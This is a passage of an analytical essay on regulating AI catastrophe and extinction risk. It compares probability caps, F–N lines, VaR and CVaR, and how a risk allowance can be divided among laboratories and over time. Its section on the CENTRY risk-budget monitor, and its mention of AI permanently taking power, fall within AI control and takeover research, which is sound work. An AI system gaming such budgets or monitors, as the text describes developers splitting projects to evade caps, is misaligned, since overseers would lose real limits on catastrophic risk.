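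In 2017, the economists Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed studies of how people choose between such risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. A regulator therefore cannot defend CVaR by appealing to public attitudes alone. But the outcomes in these studies typically leave society intact, so the studies are a poor guide to extinction, where the loss is so great largely because it is permanent.

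An official can also count the same aversion to risk twice. Suppose officials set r by asking what chance of extinction would be as bad as a recoverable catastrophe that was sure to happen. One who goes by expected loss and answers 5% gets an r of 5. Another who agrees about the severity but dreads the worst case might answer 1%, which makes r 1, and CVaR then adds its own emphasis on the worst cases. To avoid this, officials should score each outcome as if it were certain and let only the tail level reflect their attitude to risk.

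### Infinite losses and fates worse than extinction

Some people would reject any finite score for extinction. Growiec and Prettner point out that if society does not discount the future, a future in which humans never go extinct has infinite value. The expected loss and CVaR of all three plans are then infinite. A related view makes extinction lexically worse than other harms, meaning that no reduction in lesser harms can justify any increase in its probability. In both cases CVaR is of no use, and the rule becomes to minimise the probability of extinction, using lesser harms only to break ties.

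Under this rule, society would accept a recoverable catastrophe that was certain to happen in order to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Giving extinction a very high finite score avoids this and produces nearly the same results in the worked example. If extinction is 3,000 times as bad as a recoverable catastrophe, CVaR at the 99% level is 10.03 for Plan A and 5.03 for Plan C. Raising the ratio to a million would change each score by at most 0.04. Beyond a ratio of a few thousand, arguments about the size of the future have little effect on CVaR, although they still determine how much society should spend on prevention.

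Outcomes worse than extinction cause the opposite problem, because they can account for most of a plan's CVaR. Suppose one in 10,000 of Plan C's futures changes from having no catastrophe to being a permanent regime of mass suffering, which scores 1,000. C's CVaR rises from 9.75 to 19.7 at the 99% level, which puts it behind A, and from 52.5 to 152 at the 99.9% level. At both levels, this single speculative outcome contributes more to C's CVaR than the rest of the tail combined, although its score is the least certain of all.

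Greaves notes that some people do not think extinction would be very bad. They may give no weight to people who would never exist, think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or believe humans do other animals more harm than good. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that sufficiently risk-averse people who care about the whole future should prefer extinction. People with such views may consider a permanent dictatorship worse than extinction, but a scale that fixes extinction as its worst point, at 100, cannot represent that judgment. If a legislature cannot agree on the scores, it can set a separate probability cap for each band of severity, which requires agreement only on how the outcomes rank.

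## Several probability caps at rising severity

Suppose a regulator allows at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of extinction. Plan A meets both caps exactly, Plan B exceeds the cap on extinction, and Plan C exceeds the cap on catastrophe.

| Plan | Any catastrophe (cap 1%) | Extinction (cap 0.1%) | Both caps | CVaR at 99% (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.1% | passes | 14.5, fails |
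| B | 1% | 0.9% | fails | 90.5, fails |
| C | 4.05% | 0.05% | fails | 9.75, passes |

The two caps distinguish A from B without requiring a decision on whether extinction is 20 times or 20 million times as bad as a recoverable catastrophe. A CVaR limit of 10 reverses the caps' results for A and C, because most of C's recoverable catastrophes fall outside the worst 1% of futures. C would fail the two caps even if its developer eliminated the risk of extinction.

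The regulator could also cap the probability of permanent disempowerment or anything worse at, say, 0.3%. This requires agreement that extinction is worse than permanent disempowerment. People who disagree about which is worse could still cap each outcome separately.

### Two goals for nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses two such caps as benchmarks for existing reactors. Damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which enough radioactive material escapes to kill people nearby before they can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. Only core damage occurred at Three Mile Island in 1979, when part of the core melted but little of the radioactive material escaped.

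A reactor exactly at the first limit meets the second only if its containment prevents a large early release in at least nine out of ten core-damage accidents. The two caps on AI catastrophe have the same ratio. A developer whose plan has a 1% chance of catastrophe must ensure at least nine in ten of those catastrophes are recoverable, so it has a reason to work on recovery as well as prevention.

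Koessler and colleagues point out that US regulators use their safety goals mainly to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new requirements. That is a less demanding use than deciding whether a particular project may go ahead.

### F–N lines

Regulators of dangerous industries have extended the idea from two caps to a whole line of them. An F–N curve shows, for each number N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A criterion line on the same graph sets the highest allowed F for each N. The idea goes back to 1967, when F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactor sites by a line that related an accident's frequency to the amount of radioactive iodine it would release.

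Britain's best-known figure comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace-safety regulator. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure derives from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After Parliament had discussed them, ministers judged that the risk there, after improvements, was just tolerable.

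Hong Kong and the Netherlands chose full lines, which cap probability at each level of severity. DNV GL, a ship classification and risk advisory company, compared these lines in a 2015 review of risk criteria across industries.

| Criterion for industrial plants | Formula | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | F = 0.001/N | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
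| Netherlands | F = 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

Hong Kong's line has a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, and F multiplied by N stays constant. The Dutch line has a slope of −2, so the larger accident must be a hundred times as rare.

In the lecture slides *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj calculates what the steeper slope implies in money. If society would pay 7 million Swiss francs to prevent a single death, a slope of −2 implies paying 700 million to prevent each death in a 100-death accident. An accident that kills 1,000 people then counts as nearly 7 trillion francs worse than 1,000 separate deaths. Høj recommends estimating the wider consequences of large accidents directly instead of leaving them implicit in a slope.

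A sloped line also makes the severity scale necessary again. If the cap on a recoverable catastrophe is 1% and extinction is 20 times as bad, as in the worked example, a slope of −1 caps extinction at 0.05% and a slope of −2 caps it at 0.0025%. Plan A fails both caps. The regulator who wrote down 0.1% avoided this calculation, but would need some reason for choosing 0.1% over 0.05%, and that reason would probably involve how much worse extinction is. Ranking outcomes by severity is enough to apply a set of caps but not to choose them.

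Borrowing a risk limit line from industry does not solve this problem. A line with slope −1 through the British figure gives F = 0.01/N, or about one in 800 billion a year for 8 billion deaths. That is 8,000 times stricter than the limit Stuart Russell suggested for extinction. HSE warned that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and might not suit even a burst dam.

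### Are F–N lines consistent?

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that FN-criterion lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. They favoured minimising the expected harm from accidents instead. Evans and Høj (2023) set out the reasoning in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*.

A criterion line in effect scores a system by the largest ratio of accident frequency to the cap across all accident sizes, and a score above 1 fails. With caps of 1% and 0.1%, Plan A scores 1, Plan B scores 9 and Plan C scores 4.05. Because only the largest ratio counts, C would still score 4.05 if 0.35 percentage points of probability moved from recoverable catastrophe to extinction, even though its chance of extinction would be eight times as high.

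Høj gives an industrial example in which the limit is the line F = 0.01/N. One system has accidents of a single size and touches the line, so it causes 0.01 deaths a year on average. Another touches the line at every whole number up to 1,000. Its average is the sum of those frequencies, 0.075 deaths a year. Both systems are just acceptable, although the second causes 7.5 times as many deaths on average.

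The charge of inconsistency concerns what happens when a regulator combines two systems. Evans and Verlander require that two systems that are each just tolerable should be just tolerable together, with the two allowances added. Their counterexample uses a line of F = 1/N:

1. One system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people. Another has 0.01 a year, each killing 100. Each lies exactly on the line.
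2. The combined allowance is 2/N, or 0.2 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths and 0.02 with 100 or more.
3. The combined frequencies are 0.11 and 0.01, so the pair reaches only 55% of its limit.

Two projects that each fail can therefore pass together. Suppose one AI project has a 1.5% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and no chance of extinction, while another has a 0.15% chance of extinction and no other danger. The first breaks the 1% cap on catastrophe, and the second breaks the 0.1% cap on extinction. If they are assessed as one project and the caps are doubled to 2% and 0.2%, they pass even though neither has become safer, because their combined risk is about 1.65% for catastrophe, including extinction, and 0.15% for extinction alone.

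CVaR shares this defect. At the 99% level, the two projects have CVaRs of 5 and 15, and together they have about 19.25. With limits of 4.9 and 14.9, both would fail separately and pass together. Expected harm avoids the problem because the expected harm of the combined projects is the sum of their individual expected harms. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer expected harm to both rules, but not to prefer CVaR to a set of caps. It also matters less if the regulator fixes in advance what the caps cover. For example, a cap on the probability of extinction from all AI development in the world already covers every project together.

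Minimising expected harm is also difficult when extinction is possible, because it requires the severity scale that the caps were meant to avoid. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies safety engineering to AI, notes that a standard risk assessment would seem to give existential catastrophe infinite severity. Caps could then still distinguish Plan A from Plan B, even though expected harm could not.

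HSE acknowledged the method's drawbacks but said that, "in the absence of much else", it had proved helpful when used sensibly. According to DNV GL, however, HSE's 50-death criterion does not appear to be used in practice, and London Underground dropped its own F–N criteria in about 1999. When the Dutch authorities applied their industrial line to Schiphol airport, the risk to people nearby greatly exceeded it, and the airport stayed open. DNV GL took this as evidence that the line did not suit airports, whose benefits to society differ from those of a chemical plant. It recommends using such lines as guidelines that show where further safety measures might be worth their cost.

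That advice suits a regulator with many plants to compare and some accidents to learn from. It is less attractive for extinction, where the point of a cap is to stay fixed even when the benefits look large.

### Caps and CVaR at every level

A line through every level of severity amounts to a VaR limit at every tail level, because each cap on P(L > x) is the same as a limit on one VaR. Let Z be the loss from an imaginary benchmark plan whose probabilities lie exactly on the line. A plan with loss L meets every cap if

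P(L > x) ≤ P(Z > x) for every x

Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. It holds exactly when the plan's expected loss is no higher than the benchmark's under all scores that rank the outcomes in the agreed order. The caps can therefore be applied without choosing scores. In the worked example, the caps of 1% and 0.1% happen to match Plan A's probabilities, so a plan passes only if its expected loss is no higher than A's under all such scores.

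Requiring a plan's CVaR to be no higher than the benchmark's at every tail level gives a weaker condition, second-order stochastic dominance:

E[(L − x)⁺] ≤ E[(Z − x)⁺] for every x

Second-order dominance requires the plan to be at least as good as the benchmark for everyone who accepts the loss scale and thinks each further point of loss is at least as bad as the last. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance because CVaR is an average of VaRs.

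The difference matters for a fourth plan, with a 1.5% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 0.05% chance of extinction. Its total chance of catastrophe is 1.55%, so it fails the 1% cap. Compared with Plan A:

| Measure | Plan A | Fourth plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.145 | 0.125 |
| Expected excess over 5 | 0.095 | 0.0475 |
| CVaR at 95% | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| CVaR at 99% | 14.5 | 9.75 |

With only three possible losses, we need to check the expected excess only at 0 and 5, so the fourth plan dominates A to second order. It halves the chance of extinction but raises the chance of a recoverable catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points. The caps forbid this trade even though a CVaR limit at every level allows it.

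Whether the fourth plan is better than A again depends on the scale. If a recoverable catastrophe scored more than about 8.3, the fourth plan would have a higher expected loss than A and would no longer dominate it. For a regulator who trusts a score of 5, the caps reject a plan that is better than one they accept. Someone who thinks the true score could be 1 or 20 may reasonably accept that result.

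Plan C does not dominate A even to second order, because its expected loss is 0.25.

### Severity bands in AI risk assessment

Koessler and colleagues note that safety regulators more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single pair, at least for deaths. Since 2025, work on AI has begun to define the severity levels for such pairs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes standard scales for deaths, property damage and economic disruption, with grades such as 0–10 and 11–100 deaths.

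The most detailed scheme, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), has six levels of severity. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how failures lead to accidents and to estimate how likely each chain of events is.

| Level | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or more | a bad multi-car crash |
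| 2 | 20 or more | a plane crash |
| 3 | 700 or more | the attacks of September 11, 2001 |
| 4 | 40,000 or more | the Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million or more | the Second World War |
| 6 | 500 million or more | a third world war |

Each level also has equivalents in money, lost jobs, environmental damage and political disorder, so an event can qualify without killing anyone. Assessors choose a period, such as one year or five, and place the likelihood of each level of harm in a band that spans a factor of ten. They must also record their evidence and assumptions. The scheme converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

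These figures describe the risk without setting a limit on it. Wisakanto and colleagues treat acceptance criteria as a separate input to the decision, so a regulator would still have to supply the caps. Companies' own policies can be vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. The developer counts any large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm as catastrophic.

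If a regulator added caps to the six levels and made each one ten times as strict as the one before, to match the likelihood bands, the caps would tighten more slowly than the harm grows. The minimum number of deaths rises about 20-fold from level 1 to level 2 and more than 140-fold from level 5 to level 6. Even a slope of −1, which includes no special aversion to large accidents, would require level 6 to be 500 million times as rare as level 1, while tenfold steps would make it only 100,000 times as rare.

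The top level, level 6, is also too broad for comparing Plans A and B. It includes a war that kills 500 million people, an AI system that permanently takes power from humanity, and human extinction, so the regulator would have to divide the level and give extinction its own cap.

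## Dividing a risk among laboratories and years

Two projects that each break a cap can pass together if a regulator adds up their allowances. The greater danger is that projects that each meet a cap can break it together. If ten independent laboratories each have a 0.5% chance of causing human extinction and pose no other danger, each meets a 1% cap and has a VaR of 0 at the 99% level. But the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%, so together they break the cap and have a VaR of 100.

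| Laboratories | Chance of extinction | VaR of each at 99% | Joint VaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9975% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.49% | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0 | 100 |

VaR therefore fails subadditivity, because the joint VaR is 100 while the ten separate VaRs add up to 0. The axiom applies to the sum of the separate losses, which can exceed the actual loss because humanity can go extinct only once. VaR still fails, because the sum is never smaller than the actual loss and so its VaR is at least 100.

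### When VaR is subadditive

Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) argue in *Subadditivity Re–Examined* that VaR is subadditive in most practical financial applications, so banks have no reason to replace it just to get a coherent risk measure. Their main result is that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail when losses are fat-tailed with a tail index k above 1, which keeps the average loss finite. This holds even when the losses depend on one another.

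For two independent losses of the same kind, the joint VaR is about 2^(1/k) times the VaR of one, while the separate VaRs add up to twice the VaR of one. Most financial assets have a k between 3 and 5, and at k = 3 the joint multiple is 1.26, well below 2. At k = 0.5 the joint multiple is 4, so subadditivity fails.

Daníelsson and colleagues also ran simulations. When the tails were so fat that the average loss was undefined, VaR often failed subadditivity. With thinner tails, including those of a model fitted to the daily returns of Microsoft and Goldman Sachs shares, failures were rare or absent.

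They make an exception for assets that usually hardly move but occasionally jump, such as a pegged currency that may be devalued or a risky bond that pays steadily until it defaults. In one example, an asset's returns are normally distributed except for a 0.9% chance of a loss of about 10. Its VaR at the 99% level is 3.1, because the chance of a jump is just below the 1% cutoff. If an investor moves half the money into a second, independent asset of the same kind, the VaR rises to 4.9, because the chance of at least one jump is now about 1.8%.

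Extinction is an extreme case of such a jump. Looking further into the tail restores subadditivity, but only at levels where the limit is no longer useful. At the 99.9% level, each of the ten laboratories has a VaR of 100, so the joint VaR of 100 is far below the sum of 1,000, but every laboratory fails the limit. A project whose only danger is extinction passes a VaR limit when its chance of extinction is no larger than the tail mass. The joint VaR of such projects can jump from 0 to 100, so the defence of VaR fails for every project of this kind that a regulator would approve.

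### How an insurer can hide its losses

Firms can exploit the failure. Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, requires enough capital to keep the chance of ruin within a year at or below 0.5%, which is a VaR limit at the 99.5% level. *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet* (Weber, 2017) proved that a firm can shrink this requirement by splitting into subsidiaries.

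Suppose an insurer loses more than €1 billion in the worst 0.5% of years and more than €600 million in the worst 1%. As a single company it needs €1 billion of capital. The scheme then works as follows:

1. The insurer sets up two subsidiaries, each with its own capital requirement.
2. A contract makes one subsidiary pay all losses in the worst 0.5% of years, and the other pay all losses in the next 0.5%. Either can pay the losses in the remaining years.
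3. Each subsidiary now has an extreme loss in only 0.5% of years, which doesn't affect its VaR at the 99.5% level.
4. The two together need only €600 million, although the group's losses are the same as before.

If a group divides its risk among n subsidiaries, each allowed a 0.5% probability of ruin, it can raise its total permitted probability of ruin to n × 0.5%. With 200 subsidiaries the total reaches 100%, and the group needs only enough capital for its best possible year.

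*Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (2020) describes a more extreme scheme for 99% VaR, which needs at least 102 parts. One part keeps the original position, and the others bet against one another so that each loses heavily in fewer than 1% of outcomes and wins in the rest. Larger bets reduce the total requirement without limit. Weber considers unlimited reductions less relevant in practice because some subsidiaries would have to risk enormous losses.

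According to *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (2020), every risk measure that is not subadditive allows some reduction of this kind. CVaR removes the incentive because the subsidiaries' separate requirements always add up to at least the group's. Regulators who keep VaR can calculate one requirement for the whole group, as Solvency II largely does. Weber thinks this only partly works, because a firm could place some entities outside Europe or build a network that does not legally count as a group. Even with a single requirement, the group could let one subsidiary go bankrupt at its creditors' expense, so he would also make the whole group liable for each member's debts.

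### What counts as one AI project

No contract can move the risk of extinction from one laboratory to another. But an AI developer can often choose what counts as one project, which is easier than writing contracts. A developer with a 4% chance of causing extinction could meet a 1% cap in several ways:

- If the cap applies to each model, it could release eight successive models with a 0.5% chance each.
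- If the cap applies to each deployment, it could assess the same model separately as a chatbot, a coding agent, a laboratory assistant and so on.
- If the cap applies to each reporting period, it could spread the danger over four years and report every quarter, at about 0.25% a time.
- If the cap applies to each company, it could move some of the work to subsidiaries or partners.

Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit on how many percentage points a system may add to a risk. This limit has a similar weakness, because each new system could add a few more points.

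A risk can be divided this way without anyone planning it. Weber cites a result by Embrechts, Liu and Wang that separate firms trading in a market can reach the same division of losses without central control. The ten laboratories together create a 4.9% risk even without a market, although each one follows the rule honestly. Assessing each company as a whole would stop a developer from dividing its own risk, but would not limit the number of companies.

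### Dividing one allowance

It is tempting to blame the probability cap for all this, since VaR is the same rule in another form. But probability itself is subadditive. For any events A₁ to Aₙ, the union bound says that

P(at least one of A₁, …, Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ)

For the ten laboratories, this gives an upper limit of 5%, close to the true 4.9%. The mistake was to give each laboratory the whole 1% allowance. If each had a tenth of it, 0.1%, the chance that any of them would cause extinction could not exceed 1%, whether or not their failures were independent.

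The same division fixes the problem with VaR. If the laboratories' tail masses add up to t, their joint VaR at tail mass t is at most the sum of their separate VaRs. This is because the total loss can exceed that sum only if at least one laboratory's loss exceeds its own VaR, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most t. The division also prevents the insurer's scheme, because 200 subsidiaries sharing a ruin probability of 0.5% would each have to keep theirs to 0.0025%.

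This division is still necessary if CVaR replaces the cap. Each of the original ten laboratories has a CVaR of 50 at the 99% level, because a 0.5% chance of extinction makes up half of the worst 1% of outcomes. All ten therefore comply with a limit of 50 apiece. Their joint CVaR is 100, the worst possible score, because their combined chance of extinction is 4.9%, so the worst 1% of outcomes are all extinctions. Subadditivity implies only that the joint CVaR will not exceed 500, which is uninformative because the scale ends at 100.

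Subadditivity guarantees that laboratories will together stay within a joint limit of 50 if they keep to separate limits that add up to 50. Dividing that limit equally among ten laboratories gives each a limit of 5, which allows a 0.05% chance of extinction. Dividing a joint probability cap of 0.5% equally also gives each laboratory 0.05%, so the two rules lead to the same shares when extinction is the only danger.

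A regulator need not give every laboratory an equal share of the permitted risk. It might give more to a laboratory whose work is especially valuable or whose risk is especially expensive to reduce. But when a new laboratory opens, someone has to keep the total fixed, either by cutting the other shares or by making the new laboratory wait. Keeping the total fixed requires authority over all the laboratories, including those in other countries.

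### Failures that happen together

Laboratories that copy one another's methods could fail for the same reason. The next table compares the original ten laboratories with ten that keep to equal shares.

| Relation between failures | Each at 0.5%: joint chance | Each at 0.5%: joint CVaR at 99% | Each at 0.05%: joint chance | Each at 0.05%: joint CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two together | 5% | 100 | 0.5% | 50 |
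| Independent | 4.9% | 100 | 0.499% | 49.9 |
| All ten together | 0.5% | 50 | 0.05% | 5 |

The shares keep the total risk within its limit in every case, but they are ten times stricter than necessary if all ten laboratories would fail together. A regulator sure of that could give each laboratory the whole allowance of 0.5 percentage points, but the total would exceed the limit if the regulator were only partly right. For example, if 0.4 of each laboratory's 0.5 percentage points came from a flaw they all shared and the rest from independent causes, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1.4%, nearly three times the limit. The union bound is therefore the safer starting point unless there is good evidence of a common cause.

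CVaR has an advantage when catastrophes are recoverable, because several at once do more harm than one. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of a recoverable catastrophe, scored as a loss of 5, and that losses add up when catastrophes coincide.

| Relation between failures | Chance of any catastrophe | Loss if it happens | CVaR at 99% | CVaR at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two together | 1% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
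| All ten together | 0.1% | 50 | 5 | 50 |

Shares of a 1% cap limit the chance of any catastrophe in both cases, but not its size. If the failures coincide, the joint chance falls to a tenth of the cap while the loss becomes ten times as large. With CVaR shares, a regulator can limit the combined harm without knowing how the failures are correlated. At the 99% level each laboratory has a CVaR of 0.5, so the joint CVaR is at most 5. At the 99.9% level each has a CVaR of 5, so the joint CVaR is at most 50.

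This guarantee holds only if the combined loss is no greater than the sum of the separate losses. Ten recoverable catastrophes at once might destroy the ability to recover from any of them. If the combined loss scored 100 instead of 50, the joint CVaR at the 99% level would be 10, twice the sum of the shares. Rau-Bredow's point that mergers can create extra risk applies here. A regulator could hold back part of the total for such interactions, but would have to guess how much.

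### The argument that CVaR is too subadditive

Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, make a different criticism, which applies even when mergers create no new losses. A subadditive rule lets merged firms hold less capital than they held separately, and the reduction can be too large. In their example, two portfolios each have a loss that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The losses are identical whenever they are in the top tenth of that range and independent otherwise.

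| | Capital required (CVaR at 85%) | Expected loss beyond that capital |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate portfolios | 1.85 | 0.006 |
| One merged portfolio | 1.80 | 0.010 |

The merger saves 0.05 of capital but raises the expected uncovered loss by more than half, because both portfolios do badly in the worst outcomes. Dhaene and colleagues prove that a subadditive rule can prevent such increases in every outcome only if it gives almost no discount for merging.

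They propose instead the weaker condition that a merger must not increase the sum of the expected uncovered loss and the cost of capital, where each unit of capital costs ε. VaR at level 1 − ε meets this condition at the lowest total cost. CVaR also meets it at any level of 1 − ε or higher, so the criticism is a reason to choose the level carefully rather than to abandon CVaR.

The criticism has little force against a limit on extinction risk, because nobody can hold capital that would cover extinction, and merging laboratories lowers the total CVaR only slightly. If extinction counts as a loss of 100, two independent laboratories that each have a 0.5% chance of causing it have CVaRs of 50 each at the 99% level, for a total of 100. If they merged and nothing else changed, their joint CVaR would be 99.75.

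The same work makes another point, more important for AI, that mergers make simultaneous failure more likely by removing the legal barriers between firms. Owners prefer to keep businesses separate so that one can fail without ruining the others. If ten laboratories merged and used one model for everything, a single flaw could cause ten catastrophes at once that would otherwise have happened separately.

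### Dividing the allowance over time

Yearly caps raise the same problem. If the chance of a disaster is p each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − (1 − p)^100.

| Yearly chance | Chance over a century |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (Solvency II's limit on ruin) | 39% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 million (Stuart Russell's figure for extinction) | 1 in a million |

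A 39% chance of ruin over a century is tolerable for an insurer because other companies can take its place. But a regulator who wants to limit the risk of extinction to 1% over a century has to divide that 1% among the years, which allows 0.01% a year. If ten laboratories share that annual limit equally, each is allowed 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

No constant yearly cap can keep the total risk below a fixed limit forever, so the cap has to shrink over time, fast enough that the sum stays finite. For example, a cap that starts at 0.1% and falls by a tenth every year adds up to 1% over all time.

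A CVaR limit has to be divided in the same way. If extinction counts as a loss of 100, a 0.1% chance of it has a CVaR of 10 at the 99% level. A yearly limit of 10 would therefore allow that risk every year, although the CVaR for the century would be 100.

CVaR also has a difficulty of its own when a regulator reviews a plan more than once. In *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (2002), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues give two investments with equal CVaRs at the next date, whatever news arrives in between, but unequal CVaRs today. The same thing can happen on the loss scale for AI. Suppose a plan is equally likely to reach either of two situations at its next review:

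| | Recoverable catastrophe | Extinction | CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1, at the review | 5% | 0.1% | 14.5 |
| Situation 2, at the review | 0% | 0.145% | 14.5 |
| Today, before anyone knows which | 2.5% | 0.1225% | 16.6 |

With a CVaR limit of 15, a regulator would reject the plan today while knowing it would pass the review in either situation. A probability cap cannot produce this conflict, because today's probability is an average of the probabilities in the two situations. If both are below the cap, today's is too.

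One way to make the reviews consistent is to work backwards, and Artzner and colleagues describe a calculation of this kind. The regulator scores each possible situation at the last review, treats those scores as losses, and applies the measure to them again. With CVaR, this method can be extremely cautious. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100, and a plan's only danger is a 1% chance of bad news, after which extinction has a 1% chance. The plan's total chance of extinction is one in 10,000, and its ordinary CVaR at the 99% level is 1. Under the backward calculation, the bad news scores 100, and because it has a 1% chance of occurring, the whole plan also scores 100.

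### The risk budgets in CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, proposed an automatic monitor that would keep a working AI system within a risk budget. They define risk as the expected harm from the system over a stated period, and divide it among its datasets, hardware and models. Each component has its own budget, and the total is their sum:

B = B(datasets) + B(hardware) + B(models)

The monitor observes the system's behaviour to estimate how much of each budget the system is using. If a component exceeds its budget, the monitor can intervene, for example by restricting a dataset, reducing computing power or substituting a safer model.

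The shares therefore add up to a total only within one AI system, and the scheme does not connect one developer's total to another's. Ten developers could each use a full budget of B, and their combined expected harm could then reach 10B, because expected harms add up. Banerjee and Raju say that users could add components for other sources of risk, including interactions among several AI systems. A regulator who wanted a worldwide limit would still have to set one and divide it among the developers.

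The scheme also divides an allowance over time. Let δ be the permitted chance that any component exceeds its budget during the next T steps. Using the union bound, the scheme can divide δ equally, which gives each of the three components a δ/(3T) chance of exceeding its budget at each step. If δ is 1% and T is 100, that chance is one in 30,000. The guarantee holds only if the monitor underestimates these chances by no more than the same amount. The guarantee for the system's total risk also requires an extra margin for interactions among the components, which may be hard to estimate in a complex system.

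The guarantee covers only the next T steps, and the allowance starts afresh with each new period, so a system that ran for ten periods could have a nearly 10δ chance of exceeding a budget. Banerjee and Raju also prove that, under stronger assumptions, the average size of any excess, as the monitor measures it, eventually stays within a bound if the system runs indefinitely. This bound does not limit the chance that the system will ever exceed its budget, so a regulator worried about a single irreversible failure would still need an allowance for the system's whole lifetime.

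## Conditional value-at-risk as a pessimistic weighting of disputed probabilities

The worked example assumes its probabilities, but in practice forecasters disagree about them by a factor of more than a hundred. A regulator who divides an allowance among laboratories therefore has to decide whose estimates to use. CVaR seems to offer some protection because it equals the expected loss under a more pessimistic set of probabilities. How much this helps depends on whether the regulator is worried about an unlucky outcome or about inaccurate estimates.

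### The dual form

Suppose a plan has possible losses L₁, …, Lₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and t is the tail mass. Then

CVaR_α(L) = max Σ qᵢLᵢ, over all q with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/t and Σ qᵢ = 1

Imagine a pessimist who may rewrite the probabilities as unfavourably as possible, provided that no outcome becomes more than 1/t times as likely as before. The limit is 20 times at the 95% level and 100 times at the 99% level. The expected loss under the rewritten probabilities is the CVaR. The proof takes four steps:

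1. If some probability remains on a mild loss while a worse loss is below its ceiling of pᵢ/t, moving probability from the mild loss to the worse one raises the expected loss.
2. The pessimist therefore fills the ceilings in order, from the worst loss down, until the new probabilities add up to 1.
3. At its ceiling, each outcome has its original probability divided by t. The new probabilities reach 1 when the original ones add up to t, counting only part of the last outcome if necessary.
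4. The result is the average loss over the worst t of the original distribution, which is CVaR.

At the 99% level, the pessimist rewrites Plans A and C as follows.

| Plan and outcome | Original probability | Ceiling | New probability | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, extinction | 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| A, recoverable catastrophe | 0.9% | 90% | 90% | 4.5 |
| C, extinction | 0.05% | 5% | 5% | 5 |
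| C, recoverable catastrophe | 4% | 400% | 95% | 4.75 |

The totals are 14.5 and 9.75, as before. Someone who minimises expected loss using these new probabilities would make the same choice as someone who minimises CVaR. But the pessimist multiplies the chance of a recoverable catastrophe by 100 in Plan A and by only 23.75 in Plan C. The inflated probabilities therefore depend on the plan, and no single pessimistic set of probabilities reproduces every choice made by minimising CVaR.

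Rockafellar gives the general theorem. A risk measure satisfies the four coherence axioms exactly when it is the highest expected loss over some fixed set of alternative probabilities. For expected loss, the set contains only the original forecast, and for the worst possible loss it contains every forecast. VaR has no such set. Rockafellar suggests that a decision maker might use such a set out of reluctance to trust one model completely. (His tutorial prints CVaR's ceiling as 1/α, but its other formulas require 1/(1 − α).)

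### Published estimates

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to human survival. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts the human population falling below 5,000 as extinction. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI, and its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, gives separate figures for the concerned and the sceptical participants.

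*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models. The newest expert figures come from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which also reports the median forecast of four leading AI models.

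| Forecasters | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
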